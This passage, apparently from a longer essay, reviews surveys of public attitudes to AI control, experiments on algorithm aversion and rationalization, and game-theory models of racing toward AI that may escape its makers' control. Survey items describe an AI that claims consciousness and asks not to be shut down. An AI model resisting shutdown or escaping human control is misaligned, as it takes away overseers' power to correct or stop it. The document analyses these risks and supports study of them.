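Most of this research concerns AI in general or the systems people already know. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and found that almost none of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

One exception is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute campaigns on the issue and published the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. This report defines control by the conditions set out by Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders.

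After reading short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, 64 percent of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For expert-level AI, 40 percent wanted to wait for that agreement and 17 percent wanted it never developed, a total of 57 percent. Only 5 percent wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

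The sponsor's interest is a reason for caution, because whoever writes the descriptions can influence the answers. Waiting for proof of safety also sounds reasonable to almost anyone when the question mentions no downside, such as a later cure for a disease or a Chinese lead. The 64 percent combines people who would welcome superhuman AI once someone had shown it to be controllable with people who would never want it. Both groups reject a superhuman machine that people cannot control. A pollster with no stake in the result could test how firm that rejection is by including the downsides of delay in the question.

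The institute also found that 49 percent of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, and around half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, so roughly 45 percent must have expected it without supporting it. The survey does not show how many of them were resigned to it.

### Who should make the decision?

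A Swiss study comes closer to the question of control, because it asked who should decide. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, using quotas and weights to match the Swiss population. ChatGPT had come out between the two waves. The researchers described seven decisions:

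- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Respondents rated how acceptable they would find it if an AI system made each of the seven decisions, on a five-point scale. On average across the decisions, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 percent, while the share who answered "definitely acceptable" fell from 13 to 10 percent.

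Then they asked for the best way to make each decision, offering four degrees of human control:

| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The rise in "a human alone" is the largest change in the table. But the three answers that let a human overrule the machine total 90 percent in 2022 and 92 percent in 2023. People disagreed about how much AI should do, but few wanted it to make the final decision.

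Acceptance of AI depended heavily on the type of decision. It was lowest for releasing prisoners, ending therapy and choosing job candidates, and much higher for spotting fake news and setting insurance premiums. Only about 3 percent accepted AI without human oversight for ending therapy, while around 40 percent found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news. In the 2023 wave, about 40 percent wanted humans alone to make the decisions with the greatest effect on people's lives. Even for routine financial decisions, people wanted more human control than before. On a scale where higher scores mean more human control, the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans.

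Baumann and colleagues link these changes to the boom in generative AI, but with only two survey waves they cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events in those 17 months. Acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education. Overall acceptance fell while many people were getting to know the technology, and 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT by the second wave.

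A more important limit here is that the researchers told respondents to think of systems in use today and their obvious further development, and to leave out machines that surpass human intelligence, such as HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. Someone who insists on a human check for a loan program might waive it for a far more powerful system if that system clearly made better decisions, though it would otherwise be odd to do so.

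Quinnipiac put a version of that case to Americans, asking them to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent said they would still rely on AI and a human together, 14 percent on a human alone and 3 percent on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust, but the question didn't say how accurate the two would be together, and a patient could sensibly believe that a radiologist would catch some of the AI's mistakes. A harder question would be whether people still want a radiologist who makes the results worse by overruling correct readings.

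In the same poll, 80 percent said they would refuse a job in which an AI program would directly supervise them and set their tasks and schedule, while 15 percent said they would take it.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, covered a wider range of cases. They recruited 600 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 589 after excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or looked like bots. Each participant rated 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI. Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

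Participants were fairly supportive of human control over AI when it meant switching a system off, but not when it meant a user overriding safety limits. An organization shutting down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing scored 5.24, where 4 is neutral. Deleting a personal AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75. Forcing a personal AI to perform tasks that its makers had programmed it to refuse scored only 2.64, and participants linked it with risk and dishonesty.

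Risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together accounted for 91 percent of the differences in acceptability between the 100 cases. That figure may be partly inflated because people who dislike a use also tick more bad qualities for it. When the researchers corrected for this with a deliberately strict method, it fell to 47 percent. For uses by organizations, people objected more when they thought the use would make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Someone with that objection might reject even an accurate system if nobody would have to answer for its errors.

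### Control in daily life

Pew has asked about control more directly, though in a narrower sense than the one used here. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults, again from Pew's randomly recruited panel, between June 9 and 15, 2025. Only 13 percent felt they had substantial control over whether AI played a part in their lives, while 30 percent felt they had some and 57 percent felt they had little or none. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 percent in 2024, and 17 percent were comfortable with the control they had.

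The Pew figures are about people's power to avoid AI or set the terms on which it affects them. A job applicant with no say in whether an employer's software reads her CV would rightly answer that she has no control, even though the employer can switch the software off at any time. The figures therefore fit Hipólito and Podosky's complaint about who controls AI better than Turing's fear that nobody will control it.

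In the same survey, 73 percent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, but only 13 percent would accept a lot of help. About three-quarters thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, but 73 percent thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

### What pollsters have not asked

No pollster appears to have asked a probability sample in any country whether people can still stop AI, the question on which belief in inevitability depends. CBS News asked whether anyone *should* stop it, and the Future of Life Institute asked what *will* happen.

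Online polls of readers who choose to answer don't reliably measure public opinion, because people with strong feelings are more likely to vote, and collecting more votes doesn't correct for this. Interviews can show that some people are resigned, but not how many. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." He was talking about his own power, and someone who can do nothing alone may still think that Congress could act. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the idea that the United States must build something just because China is building it.

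A useful question would name an actor and a date. For example, a pollster could ask whether governments could, if they wanted to, prevent anyone from building AI before 2036 that people cannot shut down. Also asking whether governments should prevent it would separate opponents who think resistance is possible from those who have given up. Until someone asks such questions, nobody knows how widely the public shares the feeling of inevitability that Teslo found among AI's builders.

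Evidence from outside the United States is also limited. More than a quarter of the publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed covered the United States, while about a tenth covered Germany, the next most common country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, but the headings of its chapter on public opinion concern jobs, use at work, AI companions, trust and regulation. Answers can also vary with the country and the question. Baumann and colleagues contrast their results with a pre-ChatGPT British survey in which people saw more benefit than cause for concern. That survey covered a broader range of uses, including virtual assistants, and did not focus mainly on decisions with serious consequences. People in other countries may also demand human oversight, but the Swiss results alone cannot establish that.

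### Why use is not consent

ChatGPT reportedly has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one for every seven people on Earth. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots and 24 percent used them every day. The overall figure was 33 percent in 2024, though Pew changed the question between the two surveys. Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, since people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. On this view, people who complain about AI but still use ChatGPT reveal their real preference by using it.

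People who use chatbots have shown that they find them useful. Thirty percent of all adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5 percent said that chatbots hurt it. This fits the finding that few people want to stop AI altogether. But using a chatbot shows only that people prefer it to the available alternatives, and nobody can subscribe to a version of ChatGPT whose maker has agreed to stop before building a machine it cannot control. A student who gives up ChatGPT loses its help and does not noticeably slow OpenAI down.

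Most heavy users of AI want more regulation, which suggests that using AI does not express consent. In Annenberg's summer wave, 63 percent of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71 percent of those who had not used it at all. Heavy users were less pessimistic about AI, with 29 percent saying its effect on the country would be negative, against 54 percent of non-users.

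Differences by age show the same pattern. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Yet 48 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Quinnipiac found that 51 percent of Americans use AI to research topics they are curious about, but only 21 percent trust its information most or almost all of the time. People can use a tool they don't fully trust by taking a first answer from it and checking anything important.

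People also have little choice about some of their AI use. Sixty percent of American adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10 percent are not sure whether they do. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, where an employer may expect it.

Research can blur this difference. Biały and colleagues define acceptance as willingness to use AI, a common meaning in studies of technology. By that definition, people who rely on AI at work accept AI, even if they would vote to ban superintelligence.

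People's objections could still weaken as they use AI more. Eriksson and colleagues found that participants with more experience of AI judged its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5 percent of the variation between people. People who approve of AI may also be quicker to try it, and only experiments can separate the two explanations. None of these surveys rules out Kaczynski's prediction that people will hand over decisions one at a time because machines decide better, since no pollster made respondents give up anything in exchange for the human check they asked for.

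Using a product you can close is different from agreeing to live with a system nobody can overrule. No ChatGPT subscriber had seen or approved the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and using ChatGPT gave the victims no more say in it.

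## Do people come to accept what they cannot control or prevent?

Polls measure what people think of a machine before they live with it, and their opinions may change afterwards. Some psychology experiments have varied how much power people had over a machine or what they knew about it, and most found that people wanted to keep some say. Others varied how certain an outcome seemed, and found that people often judged it more favorably once they could no longer prevent it. AI that seems unstoppable combines both conditions, because people would have no power over the machine and would feel sure it was coming.

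### Machines that make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on whether people would let a statistical model make forecasts for them. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant later ranked among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model to make the same predictions. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten forecasts, so anyone who picked the model had no say in the result.

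Before choosing, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their errors, another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The model did better than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that compared these groups, people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

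The size of this effect varied. If we compare people who saw both sets of forecasts with those who never saw the model's, the published statistics correspond to a phi coefficient of 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the experiment with the weakest effect, where 0 means no relation between two yes-or-no variables and 1 means a perfect one. Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both sets, and 83 percent of them had watched the model beat the human. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, though in one of the four experiments that difference could be due to chance.

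Participants lost confidence in the model when it made small mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in people who made larger ones. Disappointment probably explains some of this. In one airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only 6.

The experiments varied what participants had seen, but gave none of them control over the model. Most of those who had not seen it make mistakes still chose it, so lack of control alone was not enough to put them off. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. They may have wanted to keep a say, or just overrated their own judgement.

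*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But they gave their own answers after receiving the advice, so they could ignore it. The two sets of results are compatible if people like machines better as advisers than as replacements.

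The spread of chatbots fits this reading. The share of American adults who use them has grown since 2024, even though chatbots often make mistakes in front of their users and the 2015 results alone might have suggested that many people would give them up. Users can disregard a chatbot's bad answer, an option that people who had picked the model in the admissions task did not have.

An AI system that nobody could stop would remove that way out, so each visible mistake should make people want to get rid of it. Dietvorst and colleagues expect less resistance where people do not see the errors, such as when a doctor uses an algorithm out of the patient's sight. A machine far more capable than people would make fewer mistakes they could recognise, so this source of resistance might weaken as control became harder.

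### A small power to adjust

The same researchers varied control directly in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a standardized mathematics test. The researchers told everyone that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then offered most of them a choice between the model and their own judgement. The groups offered this choice differed in how far those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

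| Power over the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% | not offered |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not offered | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not offered | 68% |

Giving participants some power to adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose the model by more than 40 percentage points in the laboratory experiment (phi = 0.41 to 0.44) and by 23 points in the online one (phi = 0.21). The laboratory experiment had 288 participants, including a group who did not face this choice because they could use the model's forecasts as they liked, and the online experiment had 816.

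How much control participants had hardly mattered. If the model put a student at the 50th percentile and a participant was sure the right answer was the 80th, an allowance of two percentiles let the participant enter only 52. Such a small adjustment can't correct forecasts that miss by 17.5 percentiles on average, and under the payment rule it could change a participant's bonus by ten cents at most. Participants moved the forecasts by an average of only 1.33 of the 2 percentiles allowed.

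A further experiment with about 2,000 people suggests that this has little to do with machines as such. When participants could adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles, the share choosing an algorithm's forecasts rose from 46 to 69 percent, and the share choosing another person's rose from 21 to 41 percent. People seem to want some say over any judgement they must rely on. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency, the wish to make one's own decisions, first among the reasons people reject algorithms.

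This evidence suggests that people would be less willing to rely on a machine they could not influence at all. But the participants had little to lose, and the model, a formula for predicting test results, could not resist adjustments or learn to work around them.

### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested a case closer to a machine beyond control. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while others learned that the robots could only follow commands. Those who saw the "autonomous" robots rated robots in general as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety, and to people's sense of what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and more often opposed robotics research.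 Worries about jobs, resources and safety usually explained more of these negative attitudes and this opposition than worries about human distinctiveness did.

The robots in the experiment could both work on their own and ignore orders, so the results can't show how much of the reaction came from the disobedience. A robot vacuum cleaner works on its own but stops when its owner presses the button, and few people find it threatening.

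Autonomy does not always turn people against a robot. In *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021), 163 German university students read descriptions of a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous version felt more torn about it, but they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for technology commitment, a measure of how people relate to new technology in general.

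In *Stay back, clever thing!*, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) found that, among 125 participants, those with less control over the situation felt more threatened by autonomous technology, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to it. Beliefs about human uniqueness also predicted how threatened people felt. These are correlations, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

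All three studies came out before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable machine. If their results still apply, a company that says nobody will be able to stop its machines should expect more opposition to AI research, because it is describing something much like the robots that alarmed Złotowski's participants.

### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

Experiments on certainty, however, suggest that people come to see an outcome as more desirable when it seems more likely. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people, who were Democrats, Republicans or had no party. They varied how likely a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore appeared to be, and asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate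 as more desirable when his chances seemed better, even if they opposed him. They also rated their own candidate as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose.

In the title, "sour grapes" means talking down a good thing you probably won't get, and "sweet lemons" means talking up a bad thing you probably will. In a second study, about 200 students rated possible changes to their tuition fees. Across both studies, Kay and colleagues found these reactions only when people had a personal stake in the outcome.

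If this applies to AI, the people who care most about it would adjust their views most. A translator who expects AI to take over her work would have more reason to find a bright side than someone who rarely thinks about AI. A confident forecast that superintelligence is coming could then raise approval of it without giving anyone a reason to think it would be good.

### Restrictions with and without a way out

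People can also resist pressure. Psychologists use the term reactance for wanting a freedom more when someone threatens to take it away. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) examines when people rationalize a restriction and when they resist it.

Laurin and colleagues ran two studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. In one, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and would definitely do so, while others read that the change would probably happen but that officials might still vote it down. Compared with a control group, people who thought the change was certain supported it more, and people who thought it might still fail supported it less. Across the two studies, people also valued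 the freedom at stake less when they were certain to lose it and more when they might still keep it.

Laurin argues that fighting a restriction makes sense only if one might win. If she can do nothing about it, she said, "I'm better off if I just give up."

Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were aware of it but their minds were busy with something else. People seem to resist only when they notice what they are losing and have time to think about it.

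Hearing that AI is unstoppable could make people more favourable to it if they believe the claim completely, but more opposed if they think that AI is probably coming and that governments could still prevent it. People who want a ban therefore have good reason to persuade the public that one could work.

### After the change arrives

Laurin later looked for rationalization in three field studies of people's views just before and just after a change took effect (*Inaugurating Rationalization*, 2018). Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes.

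- **A ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco.** Laurin surveyed 29 residents before it began in 2014 and 50 others in the following week. The later group was more favourable. With so few people in each group, and different people in them, this is the weakest of the three.
- **A ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario.** Smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Laurin then asked 127 of them again two days before the ban began in 2015, and another 121 two days after. Only the people she asked afterwards lowered their estimates, as if the ban had cost them less than they had first thought.
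- **Donald Trump's first inauguration.** Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January and again in the three days after he took office. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative.

The third study is the most informative because everyone already knew in January that Trump would be president, yet people adjusted further when he took office. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the shift appeared even among people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration, so a good speech doesn't explain it. Laurin had also published her analysis plan in advance, so she couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. But she followed people for only three days, and there could be no comparison group with a different president.

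Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed change overestimate how much opposition will remain once the change takes effect. If that holds for AI, the majorities who now say it is moving too fast could shrink after much more powerful systems arrive, even if those systems are no better than people feared.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin says the shift toward acceptance depends on people's needs and on the subject. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but the Court's decision to legalize same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

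### Where the predictions conflict

An executive who tells the public that uncontrollable AI is inevitable is saying both that machines will be able to disregard commands and that this outcome is certain. The first kind of claim made Złotowski's participants more hostile, and the second made Laurin's participants more favourable. No experiment described above presented both claims to the same people, so none shows which would have the stronger effect.

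The same person could have both reactions at different times, resisting an uncontrollable machine while they believed someone could stop it and starting to rationalize it when they no longer did. People might also have both reactions at once, because the threat and opposition to research that Złotowski measured are compatible with the desirability ratings that Kay collected. A person can fear a machine and still look for reasons why living with it will be bearable. That is closer to resignation than to approval, and a desirability rating doesn't distinguish the two.

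The experiments on certainty also conflict. In Kay's surveys, partisans liked an election result more as it became more likely, even when it was not certain. In Laurin's, people who thought a speed limit was probable but not certain became more hostile to it. The results probably differ because a new speed limit takes away something people can do now, whereas a new president may not. If so, a forecast that superintelligence is 80 percent likely should make people like it more if they see it as the next stage of technology, but less if they see it as the loss of their power to decide.

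Most Americans are probably closer to the "probable" group than to the "certain" one. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about half expected superhuman AI within five years, and politicians and company leaders argue in public about whether anyone can stop it. If Laurin is right, this uncertainty should keep opposition high. The polls fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence for her explanation because people could also object to the pace of AI because they think it is dangerous.

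All of these predictions extrapolate from elections, tuition fees and bans to superintelligence, since none of the experiments above told people that AI was inevitable. The cases differ in at least three ways. Voters can remove a president after four years, and a legislature can raise a speed limit again, but people could not reverse a loss of control over machines more capable than they are. Laurin attributes rationalization partly to people's wish to think well of the society they live in, and they may feel less need to defend a private company than an elected government. The stakes are also much higher. Kay's results suggest that people rationalize more when they have more at stake, but the highest stakes he studied were a presidency and a tuition bill, which participants did not think might kill them.

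Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that AI beyond human control will definitely arrive by 2036, another that it probably will but that governments could still prevent it, and a third nothing about its likelihood. They could then ask participants separately whether they approved of such AI, whether they thought objecting was worthwhile, and whether they would sign a petition against it. If belief in inevitability led only to resignation, the first group would be less willing to sign than the others but would not approve of such AI any more than they did.

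### Could token control win acceptance?

Token control was enough to get most participants to use a forecasting model, even though they knew how small that control was. Of those who could move a forecast by only two percentiles, 68 percent chose the model. The researchers had told them the limit and made them type out a sentence describing what they could do.

In the last experiment in the 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts with the model. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, by a little over half a standard deviation. Those who could make only limited adjustments were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely.

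All of them then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Thirty percent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Having had some control may have made them more willing to give it up. The researchers point out another possible reason, which is that people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how poor their own judgement was. Even so, the result resembles, on a small scale, the gradual surrender that Kaczynski predicted.

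In this task they were right to do so. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgement missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, people who adjusted the model freely by about 20, and people who used the model unchanged or adjusted it within the limit by about 18. Limiting people's control improved the results because the model forecast more accurately than they did and had no aims of its own. The same limit would be dangerous with a capable system whose goals differed from its users' goals, since they could not correct it when it mattered.

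A company could therefore win acceptance for a system by giving people small choices. It could let users set an AI agent's tone, delay a task for an hour or approve each minor step, without letting them change the system's goals or shut it down. These choices might also distract people from the restriction on their control. In the 2013 experiments, people reacted favourably to a restriction when it was not pointed out to them.

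The same can happen to the human oversight that most of the Swiss respondents wanted. An agency could formally provide this by letting an official overrule its software, but she would seldom do so if she had only thirty seconds for each case and had to defend every disagreement in writing.

People can tell whether they really control a machine only when its actions conflict with what they want on something important. An untested stop button may reassure them as much as one that works. If the button failed in public, people would learn that the machine could disregard commands, and the robot experiment suggests they would then see the machine as a greater threat. By then, they might depend on it too much to turn it off.

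## Does competition make uncontrollable AI inevitable?

Public opposition would matter little if the people who build AI could not stop even when they wanted to. The most serious argument that they cannot is based on competition. A company that slows down to make its systems safer may only lose its lead to a competitor, and a country that bans a dangerous system may only ensure that another country builds it first. Vinge asserted this in 1993 without testing it. Researchers have since expressed the argument mathematically, which makes its assumptions clear.

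### Why each side feels it must go on

Competition pushes companies to cut safety work first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, when one company cuts its safety testing to release a product sooner, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. Once they all have, their competitive positions are roughly unchanged, but each invests less in safety than it would prefer. Any company that went back to longer tests on its own would fall behind.

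Countries have more to fear from losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind the case for racing, which they oppose:

- Someone could soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.
- Controlling AGI would give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the rest of the world.
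- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing or probably will.

Anyone who accepts all four will find it hard to recommend restraint. An American president who held back would risk Chinese domination, and Chinese leaders could reason the same way about the United States.

Many people in Washington talk as if these assumptions were true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes a strategy in which maximum acceleration, combined with keeping chips and technology from China, is "the only rational play". He accepts that the competition is real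 but thinks this account of it is incomplete.

According to the argument from rivalry, everyone involved could see the danger, wish that nobody would build the machine, and still build it. If so, warning them about the danger would change nothing. The argument does not require anyone to be reckless and, unlike Ellul's, does not treat technology as a force with its own direction.

### How a race wears down safety

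Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
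3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

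Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival with the same safety level win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for no benefit. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

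s = μ/(en).

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
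|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. A team with many rivals will probably lose if it plays safe, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Enmity also raises the risk, because the more a team minds a rival winning, the more reason it has to take risks to prevent it.

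More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. When a team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if it is weak. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other conditions. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows that full knowledge is safer than private knowledge until capability matters enough, after which private knowledge is safer.

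Another exception is that more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They note that this conflicts with their results on information, since a team that hides its capabilities may find it harder to win trust. Today's AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they are probably closer to full knowledge of each other's capabilities than to ignorance, although they keep some systems secret.

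This model supports the fear that rivalry makes AI more dangerous. It can't show that dangerous AI is inevitable, because it assumes that somebody builds the AI and that the teams choose only how careful to be. Even so, disaster ranges from impossible to almost certain, depending partly on the number of teams and their enmity, both of which people can influence.

### When racing stops paying

A simpler game includes the missing choice. Two sides, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race towards AI that may escape control or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

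If its rival holds back, a side gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so both race and get 2, even though each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it captures the argument from rivalry exactly. If it described AI correctly, promises to hold back would be worth little, because each side would gain by breaking them.

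But these payoffs leave out the possibility that the machine escapes its makers. Suppose that any racing, by one side or both, carries a chance r of ruin, and that ruin is worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − r), and racing together is worth 2(1 − r) to each side. The payoffs change as follows when r is 0.4:

| What the two sides do | Payoff with no risk of ruin | Expected payoff at r = 0.4 |
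|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer | 3 for the racer |
| One holds back alone | 0 for that side | 0 for that side |
| Both race | 2 each | 1.2 each |

Racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, as it is whenever 5(1 − r) is less than 4, or r is above 0.2. If the other side races, racing is still better than holding back, since 1.2 is more than 0. The best choice therefore depends on what the other side does. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

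How confident must it be? Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. At r = 0.4, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 1.2(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. For any r above 0.2, the required confidence is 2(1 − r)/(1 + 3r):

| Chance of ruin (r) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 29% |
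| 0.8 | 12% |

The greater the danger, the less the two sides need to trust each other. They would need even less trust if each side's racing carried a separate risk. With two independent 0.4 chances of disaster, racing together would be worth only 0.72 to each side, and the confidence each needs in the other would fall from 55 to 42 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the value of racing together to 1 because a race would make catastrophes more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. A rival slightly behind could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centre that runs it. And if AI rapidly improved itself, the leading country might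 lose control of it, leaving no country with the advantage.

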